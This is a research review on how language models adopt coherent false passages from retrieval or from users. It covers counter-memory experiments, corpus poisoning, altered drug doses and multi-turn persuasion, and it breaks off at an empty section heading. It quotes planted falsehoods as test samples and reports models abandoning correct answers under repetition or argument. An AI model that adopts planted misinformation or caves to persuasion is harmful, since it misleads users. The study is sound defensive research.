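# How language models adopt coherent but false passages placed in their context

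## What happens when a model answers from retrieved text

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training on an enormous body of writing adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and the weights come to store many facts. Many products built on these models also search the web or a document store when a user asks something, and give the model the results. The model can then answer from its weights or from the documents, and the two sometimes disagree. Since 2021, researchers have tested which one models follow, and they have found that a fluent false document, supplied alone, often makes a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

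### Parametric memory and its gaps

A model's parametric memory is what it can answer from its weights alone. Researchers measure it by asking questions without supplying a document. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested GPT-4 on about 14,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions generated from the Wikidata database. It answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% wrongly. PopQA includes many obscure films and minor public figures, which lowers scores, but newer models still miss many of its questions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on a sample of 450 PopQA questions. GPT-5.5 did best with 62% correct, and DeepSeek V3 did worst with 40%.

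A model's memory can be wrong, out of date or blank. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they hold nothing about last week's news or a company's private files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages that match the question and gives them to the model before it answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), whose experiments also showed that replacing the stored documents updates what the system can answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested a very simple version, in which a search system finds text in Wikipedia and the experimenters join it to the question. Accuracy on PopQA still rose markedly for the smaller models. By 2024, ChatGPT was searching Bing and Gemini was searching Google (Wu, Wu and Zou, *ClashEval*, 2024).

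### From question to context

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a pipeline of this kind and described each stage. Suppose the question is whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer.

The system first turns the question into search queries. Wan and his co-authors wrote one query affirming the claim and one denying it to find pages on both sides, but an ordinary product doesn't have to do that. Google returns a ranked list, and the system keeps the top 20 pages for each query. Software then reduces every page to raw text, which removes images and layout. In this pipeline, it also removed the web address, publication date and page headings.

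Most pages are longer than the model needs, so the system cuts each one into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A second, smaller model converts the question and each window into lists of numbers. To score a window's relevance, meaning how closely it matches the question in wording and topic, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results (a dot product). The highest-scoring window from each page becomes a passage. The system pastes the chosen passages into the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer, including the question and any instructions.

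Nothing in this sequence checks whether a passage is true, apart from whatever Google's ranking does to favour reliable sites. A false page that directly addresses the question can score as high on relevance as a true one.

The model receives the retrieved passages in a single sequence of tokens, where a paragraph from a drug regulator has the same form as one from an anonymous blog. Unless the system labels each passage with its publisher, the model can assess their reliability only from their wording and what it learned in training. Labels help only to a limited extent, because they are also tokens and the model may not give them appropriate weight.

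Chat systems add markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's question and the output of tools (programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a database). This packaging can change the model's answer. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models the same outside value, once as the result of a tool call and once as a retrieved passage. When the value was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated it 35 percentage points less often in passage form, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 percentage points less often. The other three models showed no clear difference. But the markers only identify the channel that text came through, which is the same for true and false web pages.

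Some systems use retrieved text without pasting it into the model's context. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a variant that encodes each document as a small set of extra weights and merges them into the model. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) proposes training a separate memory on retrieved text, partly to reduce the storage and computing that conventional RAG requires. The experiments on false passages mostly concern conventional RAG.

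### The capital of the Kingdom of France

Xie and his co-authors asked ChatGPT questions such as "What is the capital of Kingdom of France?" Without a document, ChatGPT answered Paris and cited the city's central location and long history as a royal centre. The researchers then replaced Paris with Néma, a Mauritanian town also named in the dataset, and told ChatGPT to write evidence for the new claim. The prompt allowed made-up content as long as it was "as realistic as possible".

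The returned passage cites the official website of the French government, which supposedly lists Néma as the capital. It places the royal palace and the seat of government there, along with museums, galleries and businesses. The passage is coherent because its details fit together and all support the claim. If the researchers had only swapped one name in a text about Paris, the remaining details would still have pointed to Paris. A reader who knows some history might object that the Kingdom of France no longer exists, so no present government has a reason to list its capital. Noticing this takes outside knowledge because the text is consistent.

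In the test, the model receives the passage and the question with three options: the answer from memory (Paris), the answer in the passage (Néma), and "Uncertain". If it chooses Néma, the false passage has replaced its correct answer. Most models in the study usually chose the answer in such passages when they had no other evidence.

In the same dataset, the supplied passage is sometimes true and the model's own answer false. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the model named Martin Ransohoff. The researchers then gave it a passage naming Otto Preminger, the actual producer. Both true and false passages are called counter-memory if they contradict the model's unaided answer. A model that adopts the passage's answer in both cases is therefore wrong about Néma and right about Preminger.

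### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful to a passage if the passage supports it, and true if it matches the facts. "Paris" is true but unfaithful here, because the passage supports the false answer "Néma". Developers often use the term "grounding" for basing an answer on supplied text. Grounding makes the answer faithful, but whether it is also true depends on the text.

Developers still have good reason to want models to accept the text they are given. Someone who uploads this year's version of a contract does not want an answer based on last year's, or on contracts in general. Wu and his co-authors included questions about news reports from March 2024 because a model cannot answer them properly without the article. A model that relied on its training data instead would be useless in both situations. Xie and colleagues called the readiness to accept outside text a "two-sided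 coin" because it lets a model take in false information as well as corrections.

Varlamov and colleagues classify the possible cases by whether the model's own answer is right and whether the outside source is right. Their source was a tool result, but the scheme fits a retrieved passage just as well.

| Model's own answer | Passage | Best response | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the shared answer | Little, unless the model drifts to some third answer |
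| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer from memory | The passage deceives the model |
| Wrong | Right | Adopt the passage's answer | The model refuses a correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Point out the conflict and decline to choose | The model swaps one error for another, or keeps its own |

Adopting a passage's claim is right when the claim is true and the model's memory is wrong or blank. It is an error when the claim is false, most clearly when the model would have answered correctly without the passage. However, some questions are about the document itself. If a passage names Néma as the capital of France and a user asks which city the passage names, the correct answer is "Néma", not "Paris".

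Wu and colleagues define context bias as answering wrongly when the passage is wrong and the model's own answer was right, and prior bias as answering wrongly when the passage is right and the model's own answer was wrong. They insist on measuring both, because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly on a test made only of false ones. The experimenter knows whether the passage and the model's own answer are right, but the model can only infer this from the text and from a memory that may itself be wrong. Its answer may also give users no sign of a conflict. Varlamov and his co-authors had two people read 120 answers in which a model had followed a wrong tool result, and none of the answers mentioned any disagreement.

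### Adoption rate and memorization ratio

Two numbers recur in this research. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer stated in the supplied passage. The memorization ratio compares only two kinds of answer:

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is how often the model gives its memory answer and f_c is how often it gives the answer from the counter-memory. A low M means that the model usually gives the counter-memory answer.

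In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each paired with one passage that contradicts the model's memory answer, a model gives its memory answer 10 times, the passage's answer 80 times, and "uncertain" 10 times. Its adoption rate is 80%. Its memorization ratio, which excludes the uncertain replies, is 10 / (10 + 80), or about 11%. A more cautious model that gives 5 memory answers, 40 passage answers and 55 uncertain ones has the same ratio, 5 / (5 + 40), though it adopted half as many passages.

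In real data too, models with similar memorization ratios can adopt false passages at different rates. In the *ClashEval* cases where only the model's own answer was correct, GPT-3.5 kept that answer 23.7% of the time and took the passage's answer 62.6% of the time, while Llama 3 kept its own 20.8% of the time and took the passage's 52.9%. Their memorization ratios are 27% and 28%, but their adoption rates differ by ten points because Llama 3 gave some third reply in 26.3% of cases. A third reply could be another wrong answer as well as a refusal, so it doesn't always reflect caution. In one test by Xie and his co-authors, which used true-or-false questions with one passage supporting the model's answer and two against it, Google's PaLM 2 chose "Uncertain" 49% of the time. The ratio reported for that test, 52.9%, therefore describes only about half of the questions.

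A larger problem with both numbers is that they don't show whether the passage was true. The 80 adoptions in the invented example could all be corrections, all be errors, or be a mixture. Splitting the cases by whether the passage was correct solves this. In *MemToC*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the tool almost regardless of what it returned. When its own answer was wrong and the tool result was correct, it adopted the result in 93.1% of cases, which would look like good judgement if reported alone. When its own answer was right and the tool result was wrong, it kept its answer in only 17.1% of cases.

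### What the instruction asks for

The interpretation of an adoption test also depends on the instructions given to the model. If experimenters tell it to "use only the text above," a model that answers "Néma" has followed instructions. A false answer is more clearly an error when the question is open, because the model must then choose between the passage and its memory.

Studies differ in whether they tell the model to use its own knowledge. Wan and colleagues instructed their models to "Use only the information in the above text" because they wanted to see which of two opposing passages a model found more convincing, without the influence of its prior opinion on the question. Their results therefore cannot show how often a model would reject both passages if it were free to. When Xie and his co-authors showed a model counter-memory alone, they told it to answer from the given information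 "and your knowledge".

To measure the effect of instructions, Jeripity Venkata varied them while keeping the false text the same. The text was a single invented sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When the sentence came before the question with no instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. He then tested two instructions on a subset of 100 questions. When he told the models to answer only from the document, all five did so in every case he counted. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick in 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

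These percentages seem to leave out replies that matched neither answer. His own breakdown by how well known each subject was implies about 41% for Llama and 63% for DeepSeek over all 100 questions. The study is one independent researcher's preprint, built on bare sentences and weighted towards films and books, so the exact values deserve less trust than the size of the swing, which is hard to explain away. The strongest models evidently could still give their own answers with the false sentence in context, but they almost never did so without an instruction.

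However, an instruction does not fully control whether a model answers from the passage or from its own knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions and told it to rely on its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. The contradicting passages were full texts from existing datasets, in which a question can have more than one defensible answer, so they gave the model far more to go on than one invented sentence does. That and Jeripity Venkata's explicit warning about errors may account for much of the difference from his results. The model's own knowledge also affected its answers when it was told to use only the passage. It did about 31 points worse when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge than when the two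 agreed.

Smaller changes in wording also matter. Varlamov and his co-authors phrased the same instructions three ways, and the share of correct answers that a given model kept after seeing a wrong tool result varied by 7 to 15 percentage points, enough to change how the models ranked. In one sentence of the prompt, they told the model only that it could not call the tool again. When they removed that sentence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed correct results 9.3 points less often and was no better at resisting wrong ones.

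## 2021 to 2023: models resist edited passages and accept coherent ones

### One changed name

In 2021, developers feared that question-answering systems would ignore the documents they retrieved and repeat answers memorized in training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), one of the early experiments on this conflict, tested for this by changing one name in a passage and leaving the rest alone.

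One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage reports that the country declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. Their software replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so a model would answer "Taiwan" if it followed the passage and "Germany" if it relied on memory. The software could replace any answer that was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and it picked the replacement at random from other answers of the same kind in the dataset. The researchers graded a sample by hand and found that 84% of the edited passages were grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals, but the software did not adjust the text around the replaced answer.

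They tested T5, which writes its answer freely, and a version of RoBERTa that could only copy words from the passage. Both kinds of model are older than today's chatbots. They trained the models on question-answering datasets, mainly Natural Questions, which pairs questions with answers from Wikipedia. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model had it in its weights, since the model could have read "Germany" in the passage.

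T5 rarely gave the substituted name in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news stories did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name. For example, after reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", T5 answered "the oiled bird".

T5 kept to memory far more often when the answer had appeared in its training set. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from that set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On the training questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million weights to 50% or more for one with 11 billion. In 2021, that trend suggested that much larger models would answer from memory even more often.

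Training explains part of the result. T5 was trained on one retrieved passage per question, and Longpre and colleagues found that it relied more on memory when those passages were poor. RoBERTa, trained on passages that always contained the answer, almost never gave the memorized answer. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that reads many passages at once. When they trained it on several passages per question, its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a second question set. So some models usually followed passages whose answers had been swapped, even before the large chatbots.

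Longpre and colleagues counted the answer "Germany" as the failure, because they wanted systems that could keep up with changing facts. They therefore added passages with swapped answers to T5's training data. The memorization ratio on its training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. The extra training made T5 better at using true passages, but also more likely to repeat false claims, such as that America fought Taiwan. When the researchers replaced a number or date with a word of another type, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They thought this resistance to absurd swaps might give some protection against planted misinformation.

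### A passage written around the false answer

Xie and colleagues suspected that models rejected swapped passages because the passages were badly made. They had ChatGPT write whole passages, like the one about Néma, and took several steps to make sure each one contradicted something the model remembered.

They first asked the model a question without a document and told it to give an answer and some supporting background. When asked who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, ChatGPT named Antonio Vivaldi and added that the work premiered in Venice in 1714. This recorded the model's memory directly, which the 2021 test had not done. The researchers discarded questions that the model declined to answer.

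They then chose a rival answer. For PopQA, they used another name of the same kind, in this case Yasunori Mitsuda, a composer of video game soundtracks. Their other dataset, StrategyQA, consists of true-or-false questions that require several facts, so they reversed the answer. In ChatGPT's passage about Mitsuda, a director named Davide Livermore invites him to write the opera, Mitsuda spends several months studying the Italian tradition, and the work opens at La Scala in Milan in 2019.

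A separate model then judged whether each passage entailed its answer, meaning that anyone who accepted the passage would also have to accept the answer. The researchers inspected 200 of these judgements and agreed with 99%. They also gave the answering model its own background text and repeated the question, dropping the case if the answer changed. ChatGPT changed 4.7% of its answers on PopQA. In a case from StrategyQA, ChatGPT first answered no when asked whether an NBA game could be completed within the span of the Six-Day War, even though its own background text gave the length of a game as about two hours. It changed its answer to yes when given that text again.

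After filtering, 7,945 of the 14,267 PopQA questions remained for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4. The model's memory was fairly stable on these questions, so a model that gives up its answer is changing more than a guess. But the remaining passages also clearly support their answers, which web pages often don't do.

### Washington, London and the stubborn cases

For comparison, the researchers also made swapped passages of the older kind from background text the model had written. One stated that London is the capital of the USA and that the Washington Monument is one of its landmarks. The swap had changed the city's name but left in a famous monument from the real capital, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to keep their answers from memory when given passages like this, although they were instructed to use the supplied text, but they mostly chose the passage's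 answer when the passage was newly written.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested models with two passages that both supported the rival answer. On PopQA, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. These models are now several generations old. When the researchers supplied evidence for both answers, models preferred passages that agreed with their memory.

Vicuna-7B, a small open model, seemed more resistant on StrategyQA, with a memorization ratio of 44.9% when both passages contradicted its remembered answer. But a model that ignored the passages and picked "true" or "false" at random would score about 50%, so the ratio could reflect either a firm memory or a failure to use the text.

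The researchers also read 50 randomly chosen cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a newly written passage supporting a different one. They could explain 34 by something in the question or the passage. Some questions concerned common sense. A passage claiming that snow is black also said that ice crystals reflect all colours and so look white, which undermined its claim. Other questions gave away the answer, such as which sport was played at EuroBasket 1953. The passage for "cycling" described a cycling race held alongside the basketball, so it barely contradicted the right answer. In a third group, the passage was ambiguous. One called the horror film *The Fly* a romance and focused on the love story between its two scientists, which the film does contain.

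The researchers concluded that only a small fraction of cases showed real stubbornness. The sample of 50 is too small to estimate that fraction, and 16 of the cases remain unexplained. The snow passage also shows that the entailment check did not guarantee coherence, because a passage could state its claim clearly enough to pass and still contradict itself two sentences later.

### False text in a searchable collection

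These tests gave the false passage directly to the model. In a working system, a search must first retrieve it, usually alongside true passages. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) included this search step by adding false documents to Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and to a news collection of 3.3 million passages. They used about 1,500 questions for each collection and added one false document per question. The additions came to about 0.1% of the news passages and at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia passages.

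OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) wrote all the false text. One question asked how effective a Covid-19 vaccine would have to be to satisfy Anthony Fauci's hopes in June 2020. The right answer was 70 to 75%, and the chosen false answer was 50%. In three conditions, GPT-3.5 wrote a new article supporting 50%, changed as few details as possible in a real article, or restated the false answer in ten different wordings without an article. In a fourth condition, the researchers only asked it for a background document on the question, so any errors were accidental.

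They searched with either BM25, which matches the words of the question, or DPR, which matches its meaning. A reader model, either Fusion-in-Decoder or GPT-3.5 itself, then produced the answer from the search results. For two of the four combinations, the table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, as measured by exact match with an accepted answer.

| Text added | DPR + Fusion-in-Decoder, Wikipedia | BM25 + GPT-3.5, Wikipedia | DPR + Fusion-in-Decoder, news | BM25 + GPT-3.5, news |
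|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 28.2 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| Background document with accidental errors | 47.4 | 28.3 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| New article for the false answer | 42.3 | 22.6 | 15.7 | 13.4 |
| Real article with few changes | 42.8 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 24.7 |
| Ten restatements of the false answer | 30.5 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 8.6 |

Across all four combinations, the three deliberate kinds of false text cut accuracy by 14 to 54% of its starting value with DPR and by 20 to 87% with BM25. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 28.2% to 3.5% after the researchers added the ten restatements to Wikipedia. Accuracy fell more overall on the news questions, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of good evidence in the news collection.

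These falls in accuracy do not measure how often the systems adopted the false text, because any wrong answer lowers accuracy, even one that nobody planted. False text can also lower accuracy just by pushing true passages out of the search results. The experiment does show that a tiny amount of false text, aimed at particular questions, could spoil many answers even when most of the collection was sound.

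Pan and colleagues also tried some remedies. They warned GPT-3.5 that a small portion of the passages "may be designed to mislead you". With DPR retrieval on the Wikipedia questions, the warning raised accuracy from 30.1% to 32.5% against new articles, lowered it from 27.3% to 25.5% against edited ones, and made no difference against restatements. Retrieving more passages to dilute the false ones barely helped and sometimes made things worse. Splitting the passages into groups, getting an answer from each group and taking a majority vote worked better, raising accuracy against restatements from 23.7% to 29.0%. Voting takes more compute because the model runs several times for each question.

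### Whether coherence explains the difference

Xie and colleagues attributed the high acceptance of their passages to coherence. Their comparison of swapped and newly written passages supports this, because they gave both kinds to the same models. A model had also written the swapped passages, apart from the changed names, so a preference for model-written prose can't by itself explain the difference. Comparing their numbers with those from 2021 provides much weaker evidence, because nearly everything else had changed. T5 was a small model trained for one task, while ChatGPT was a general assistant trained to follow instructions.

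Still, the two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence. A swapped passage often contains traces of the memory answer, as the one about London contained the word "Washington". *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises why models fail to update their answers from context. It lists incoherent text and the appearance of the memory answer as separate causes, and a swap can introduce both at once.

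The new passages were also more emphatic. ChatGPT wrote its background text to explain an answer, but it was told to write the counter-memory to support a claim. One version of the passage about Néma begins by saying that the town is "indeed" the capital and ends with "there is no doubt". Such repetition and emphasis might sway a model whether or not the details fit together.

Text that a model writes for a question tends to be more direct than text that a search engine finds. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured this by word overlap, the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. On a set drawn from Natural Questions, passages written by Llama 2 13B had an overlap of 0.19 with the question, against 0.12 for retrieved passages of almost the same length. On TriviaQA, the overlap was 0.32 against 0.18. The written passages also consisted of complete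 sentences, while the retrieved ones could break off mid-sentence. These differences matter when comparing the results of 2023 with those of 2021, because Longpre and colleagues made their swaps in existing documents. They matter less within the 2023 study, where a model wrote both kinds of text and the sentence about London failed even though it stated the false claim directly.

Models also adopt bare assertions, which is harder to reconcile with the coherence explanation. The ten restatements in the pollution experiment had no story or supporting details, yet they did far more harm than full articles. This may be partly because they closely matched the question, which made them easy to retrieve, and because they repeated the false answer ten times. But in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted a single invented sentence in nearly every case when no instruction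 came with it.

Details did help the rival passage when the context also contained a passage supporting the memory answer. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one full passage for each answer, it chose the rival answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when they cut the rival passage down to its bare answer and left the other intact. Cutting only the passage supporting the memory answer made almost no difference. ChatGPT kept its memory answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% when both passages were full.

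A model keeps its answer more easily when something in the context still supports it, and this explanation fits the results better than coherence in general. The monument in the passage about London supports the true answer, as does the white light in the passage about black snow. A bare false sentence contains no such support, and neither does the account of Mitsuda at La Scala. On this view, coherence matters mainly because a coherent false passage contains no reminder of the true answer. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied the reminders while holding directness and emphasis constant.

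### Multiple choice, and the share of true passages

The multiple-choice format of the 2023 test could also have raised or lowered the ratio. Xie and colleagues chose it because models that answered freely often mentioned both candidates, which made the replies hard to score automatically. The format excluded replies such as "the passage says London, but the capital is Washington", which would be useful to a reader, and stray third answers, which T5 had often given. The options also included the model's memory answer, and seeing it may have helped the model keep it.

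Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used passages from the same dataset in another format. They gave a model a passage and a claim that stated the memory answer, and asked whether the claim was true. They scored the passage's effect as the shift in the model's probabilities divided by the largest possible shift. For example, if the probability of "False" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that is half of the largest possible rise, from 0.2 to 1. They averaged this over the replies "True", "False" and "None", and counted shifts away from the passage's position as negative.

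Passages that opposed the claim often received negative scores, meaning the model moved away from what it had just read. The effect was stronger on this dataset than on the others Hagström and colleagues tested. This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because the models also differed. Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B are both far smaller than GPT-4, and Llama showed less of the effect. Hagström and colleagues also argue, based on a separate check, that the change of format did not alter how a model processed the text. But their result does show that the passages alone don't guarantee that a model will accept them.

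Another problem is that many of the 2023 passages, like the one about *The Cardinal*, were true. Before any filtering, ChatGPT had answered 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly, so roughly half of its counter-memory would have been corrections. For the questions it got wrong, Xie and colleagues could also use Wikipedia passages in the tests with several pieces of evidence, so some of the opposing text was real. They do not report separate results for true and false passages.

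This could have had only a limited effect. Suppose that half of the answers behind ChatGPT's ratio of 3.7% came from questions it had originally got right. Its ratio on the false passages would then be at most 7.4%, and only if it accepted every correction and kept its memory answer only when that answer was right. Even then, it would have taken the false answer more than nine times out of ten when it chose between the two. The filters may have changed the mixture, but even if only a quarter of the answers involved false passages, the ratio for them could not exceed 15%. For GPT-4, with half the answers involving false passages, the ratio for them would be at most about 18%.

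The comparison with swapped text may be cleaner in this respect. The researchers made those swaps by finding the true answer in the model's background text and replacing it. Taken literally, this works only where the model's text contained the true answer, which normally means the model had answered correctly. If so, the newly written passages for the same questions were false, and the models that preferred them were misled rather than corrected.

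### Passages from real searches

Search engines seldom return text that suits a question as well as these passages did. Hagström and colleagues collected 5,490 pairs of fact-checked claims and web passages and had people judge whether each passage supported or refuted its claim. About half of the retrieved passages took no clear position or lacked enough information to settle the claim. The retrieved passages were also longer and more hedged than those of Xie and colleagues, and more often omitted the people or places in the claim.

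Llama and Pythia reacted less strongly to this real text than to the artificial datasets. Supporting passages influenced them less, and refuting passages rarely made them more likely to accept the claim. In the 2023 dataset, the best predictor of how much Llama used a supporting passage was the share of the claim's words that the passage repeated. That relationship did not hold for the web passages, where no single property of the text, such as its length or reading difficulty, predicted much. Refuting passages from fact-checking sites had more influence than others, possibly because these sites address a claim directly and give several arguments against it. These are correlations from two small models, so they can't establish which of those features caused the greater influence.

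## From 2023 to 2026: how plausibility and persuasion change acceptance

The 2023 experiments did not distinguish between small and large errors. A passage that raised a drug dose by half and one that raised it tenfold would both have counted as counter-memory, though a doctor would spot the second much sooner. In 2024, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of an error's size by giving models versions of the same document with the answer altered by varying amounts.

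### Slight errors and absurd ones

Their dataset, *ClashEval*, covers six subjects. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages: 249 on drug doses from the medical reference site UpToDate, 238 on Associated Press news, 191 on Olympic records, and 200 each on years, names and places in Wikipedia articles. The researchers then changed the answer in each page. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. Each name and place got a slight, a significant and a comical replacement. Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami could become Fort Lauderdale, the fictitious Marisole or Miameme.

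One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The original page gives 30 mg. GPT-4o's answer depended on the version of the page it received:

| Dose in the document | Change | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | × 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | × 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | None | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | × 1.5 | 45 mg |
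| 300 mg | × 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's own answer of 20 mg was wrong. It gave the correct maximum dose, 30 mg, when shown the original page, but answered 45 mg when shown a page altered to give that figure. It rejected 300 mg even though it had not known the correct dose, so it probably had a rough idea of a normal one. That was enough to rule out the most extreme values but not to produce a correct answer, since it returned to 20 mg each time it rejected a value.

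An absurd edit sometimes led a model to the correct answer. When asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv from memory. It changed its answer to Sevastopol when given a page that said so, but when the page said "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which was correct.

Across the dataset, the models followed a document less often the further its value was from the original, and less often when they had given their own answer a high probability beforehand. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the wrong value 30% less often than GPT-4o.

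When only the model's own answer was correct, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 49.0%, Claude Sonnet in 40.1% and Claude Opus in 31.3%. These rates average over errors of every size, including absurd ones, so the models must have adopted the mildest errors more often. When only the document was correct, Claude Opus adopted its answer 90.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o, so its resistance to false documents did not come from ignoring documents in general.

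GPT-4o adopts false content from edited pages at a high rate, given that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to reject swapped names in 2023. One possible reason is that a page with a changed number contains fewer clues to the original answer than a page with a changed name, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The rates also cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without the document. GPT-4o did so for 62.8% of the Olympic records but only 8.8% of the news items, which came from March 2024. On most news questions, it had no correct figure to compare with the document's and could at best estimate whether the document's figure was likely.

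Some of the reference answers are doubtful too. The published examples give 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require an average speed of more than 700 km/h. The deliberately false answer, ten times as long at a little over eight minutes, is closer to a real time, which would be more than twelve minutes. Mistakes like this make the measured link between plausibility and adoption less clear, at least for sports records.

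### Arguments from a user

A false claim can also come with arguments in its favour. In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how much such arguments matter when models already answer a question correctly. They took 500 simple questions each from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Natural Questions and TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions). GPT-4 had answered all of them correctly, and they tested every other model only on the questions that it also got right.

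GPT-4 then wrote a false claim for each question and three kinds of argument for it. One question was who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The correct answer is Jonah, and the false claim named Noah. The logical appeal argued that the only whale large enough to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time. In the credibility appeal, the speaker claimed to have spent a lifetime studying Aramaic, Hebrew and Greek. The emotional appeal asked the model to imagine how astonished people would be to hear that the survivor of the flood had also been inside a whale. For comparison, the researchers also tried simply repeating the claim.

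In each conversation, the user began with the bare claim and then sent up to three more messages, all of a single kind. After every turn, the researchers asked the original question again as multiple choice, with "don't know" among the options, and left this check out of the chat history. They checked separately because a model could agree with the user in its reply but still choose the right option when asked outside the conversation. ChatGPT did this at some point in roughly a quarter to nearly half of the conversations, depending on the question set.

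By the fourth turn, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 78.2%. The rates for two versions of Vicuna, another open model, were between those of ChatGPT and Llama or just below ChatGPT's. The bare claim in the first turn had already changed 4.1% to 63.4% of answers, depending on the model and the questions.

Arguing for the claim could change more answers than repeating it. Of the four strategies, the logical appeal changed the most answers in 15 of 20 comparisons (five models, each tested on four sets of questions), and the credibility appeal changed the most in the other five. Repetition still had an effect on most models. With ChatGPT, 60 to 70% of the changes under repetition came after a single unsupported sentence, and the rest came over three more turns of repeating the claim. Repetition had almost no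 effect on GPT-4, so the arguments mattered more for that model.

Some of the changes may reflect unstable answers rather than persuasion. GPT-4 had answered every question correctly when the researchers selected them, but it missed 4.6% at the first check, before any conversation. The researchers excluded those questions from the conversations. But a wrong answer at any of the four later checks counted as a change, so other unstable answers had four chances to change without persuasion.

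The claims in this test came from a user, so the results are limited evidence about retrieved text. The researchers observed that models tend to assume a user means well, and a model may not extend that assumption to a web page. A user can also return to a claim after the model objects, whereas a search normally supplies a page once. The percentages show that the models of 2023 could abandon even simple, well-known facts, but they don't measure how often models adopt false passages.

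Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine newer models and measured misleading and corrective persuasion separately. After three turns of repetition, the stronger closed models abandoned 32.2% of their right answers and corrected 78.1% of their wrong ones. Open models abandoned 76.0% and corrected 84.4%, so they distinguished much less between true and false claims. Logical arguments led the closed models to abandon 40.3% of their right answers, but were no more effective than repetition on the open models. These figures combine knowledge and safety questions.

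Emotional appeals worked worst in that study, but they can succeed. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 wrote "The Earth is flat" after the user made their dispute about trust between them. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens, and the model might still have answered a separate question correctly, as ChatGPT often did after agreeing with a user.

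### Three passages, some of them false

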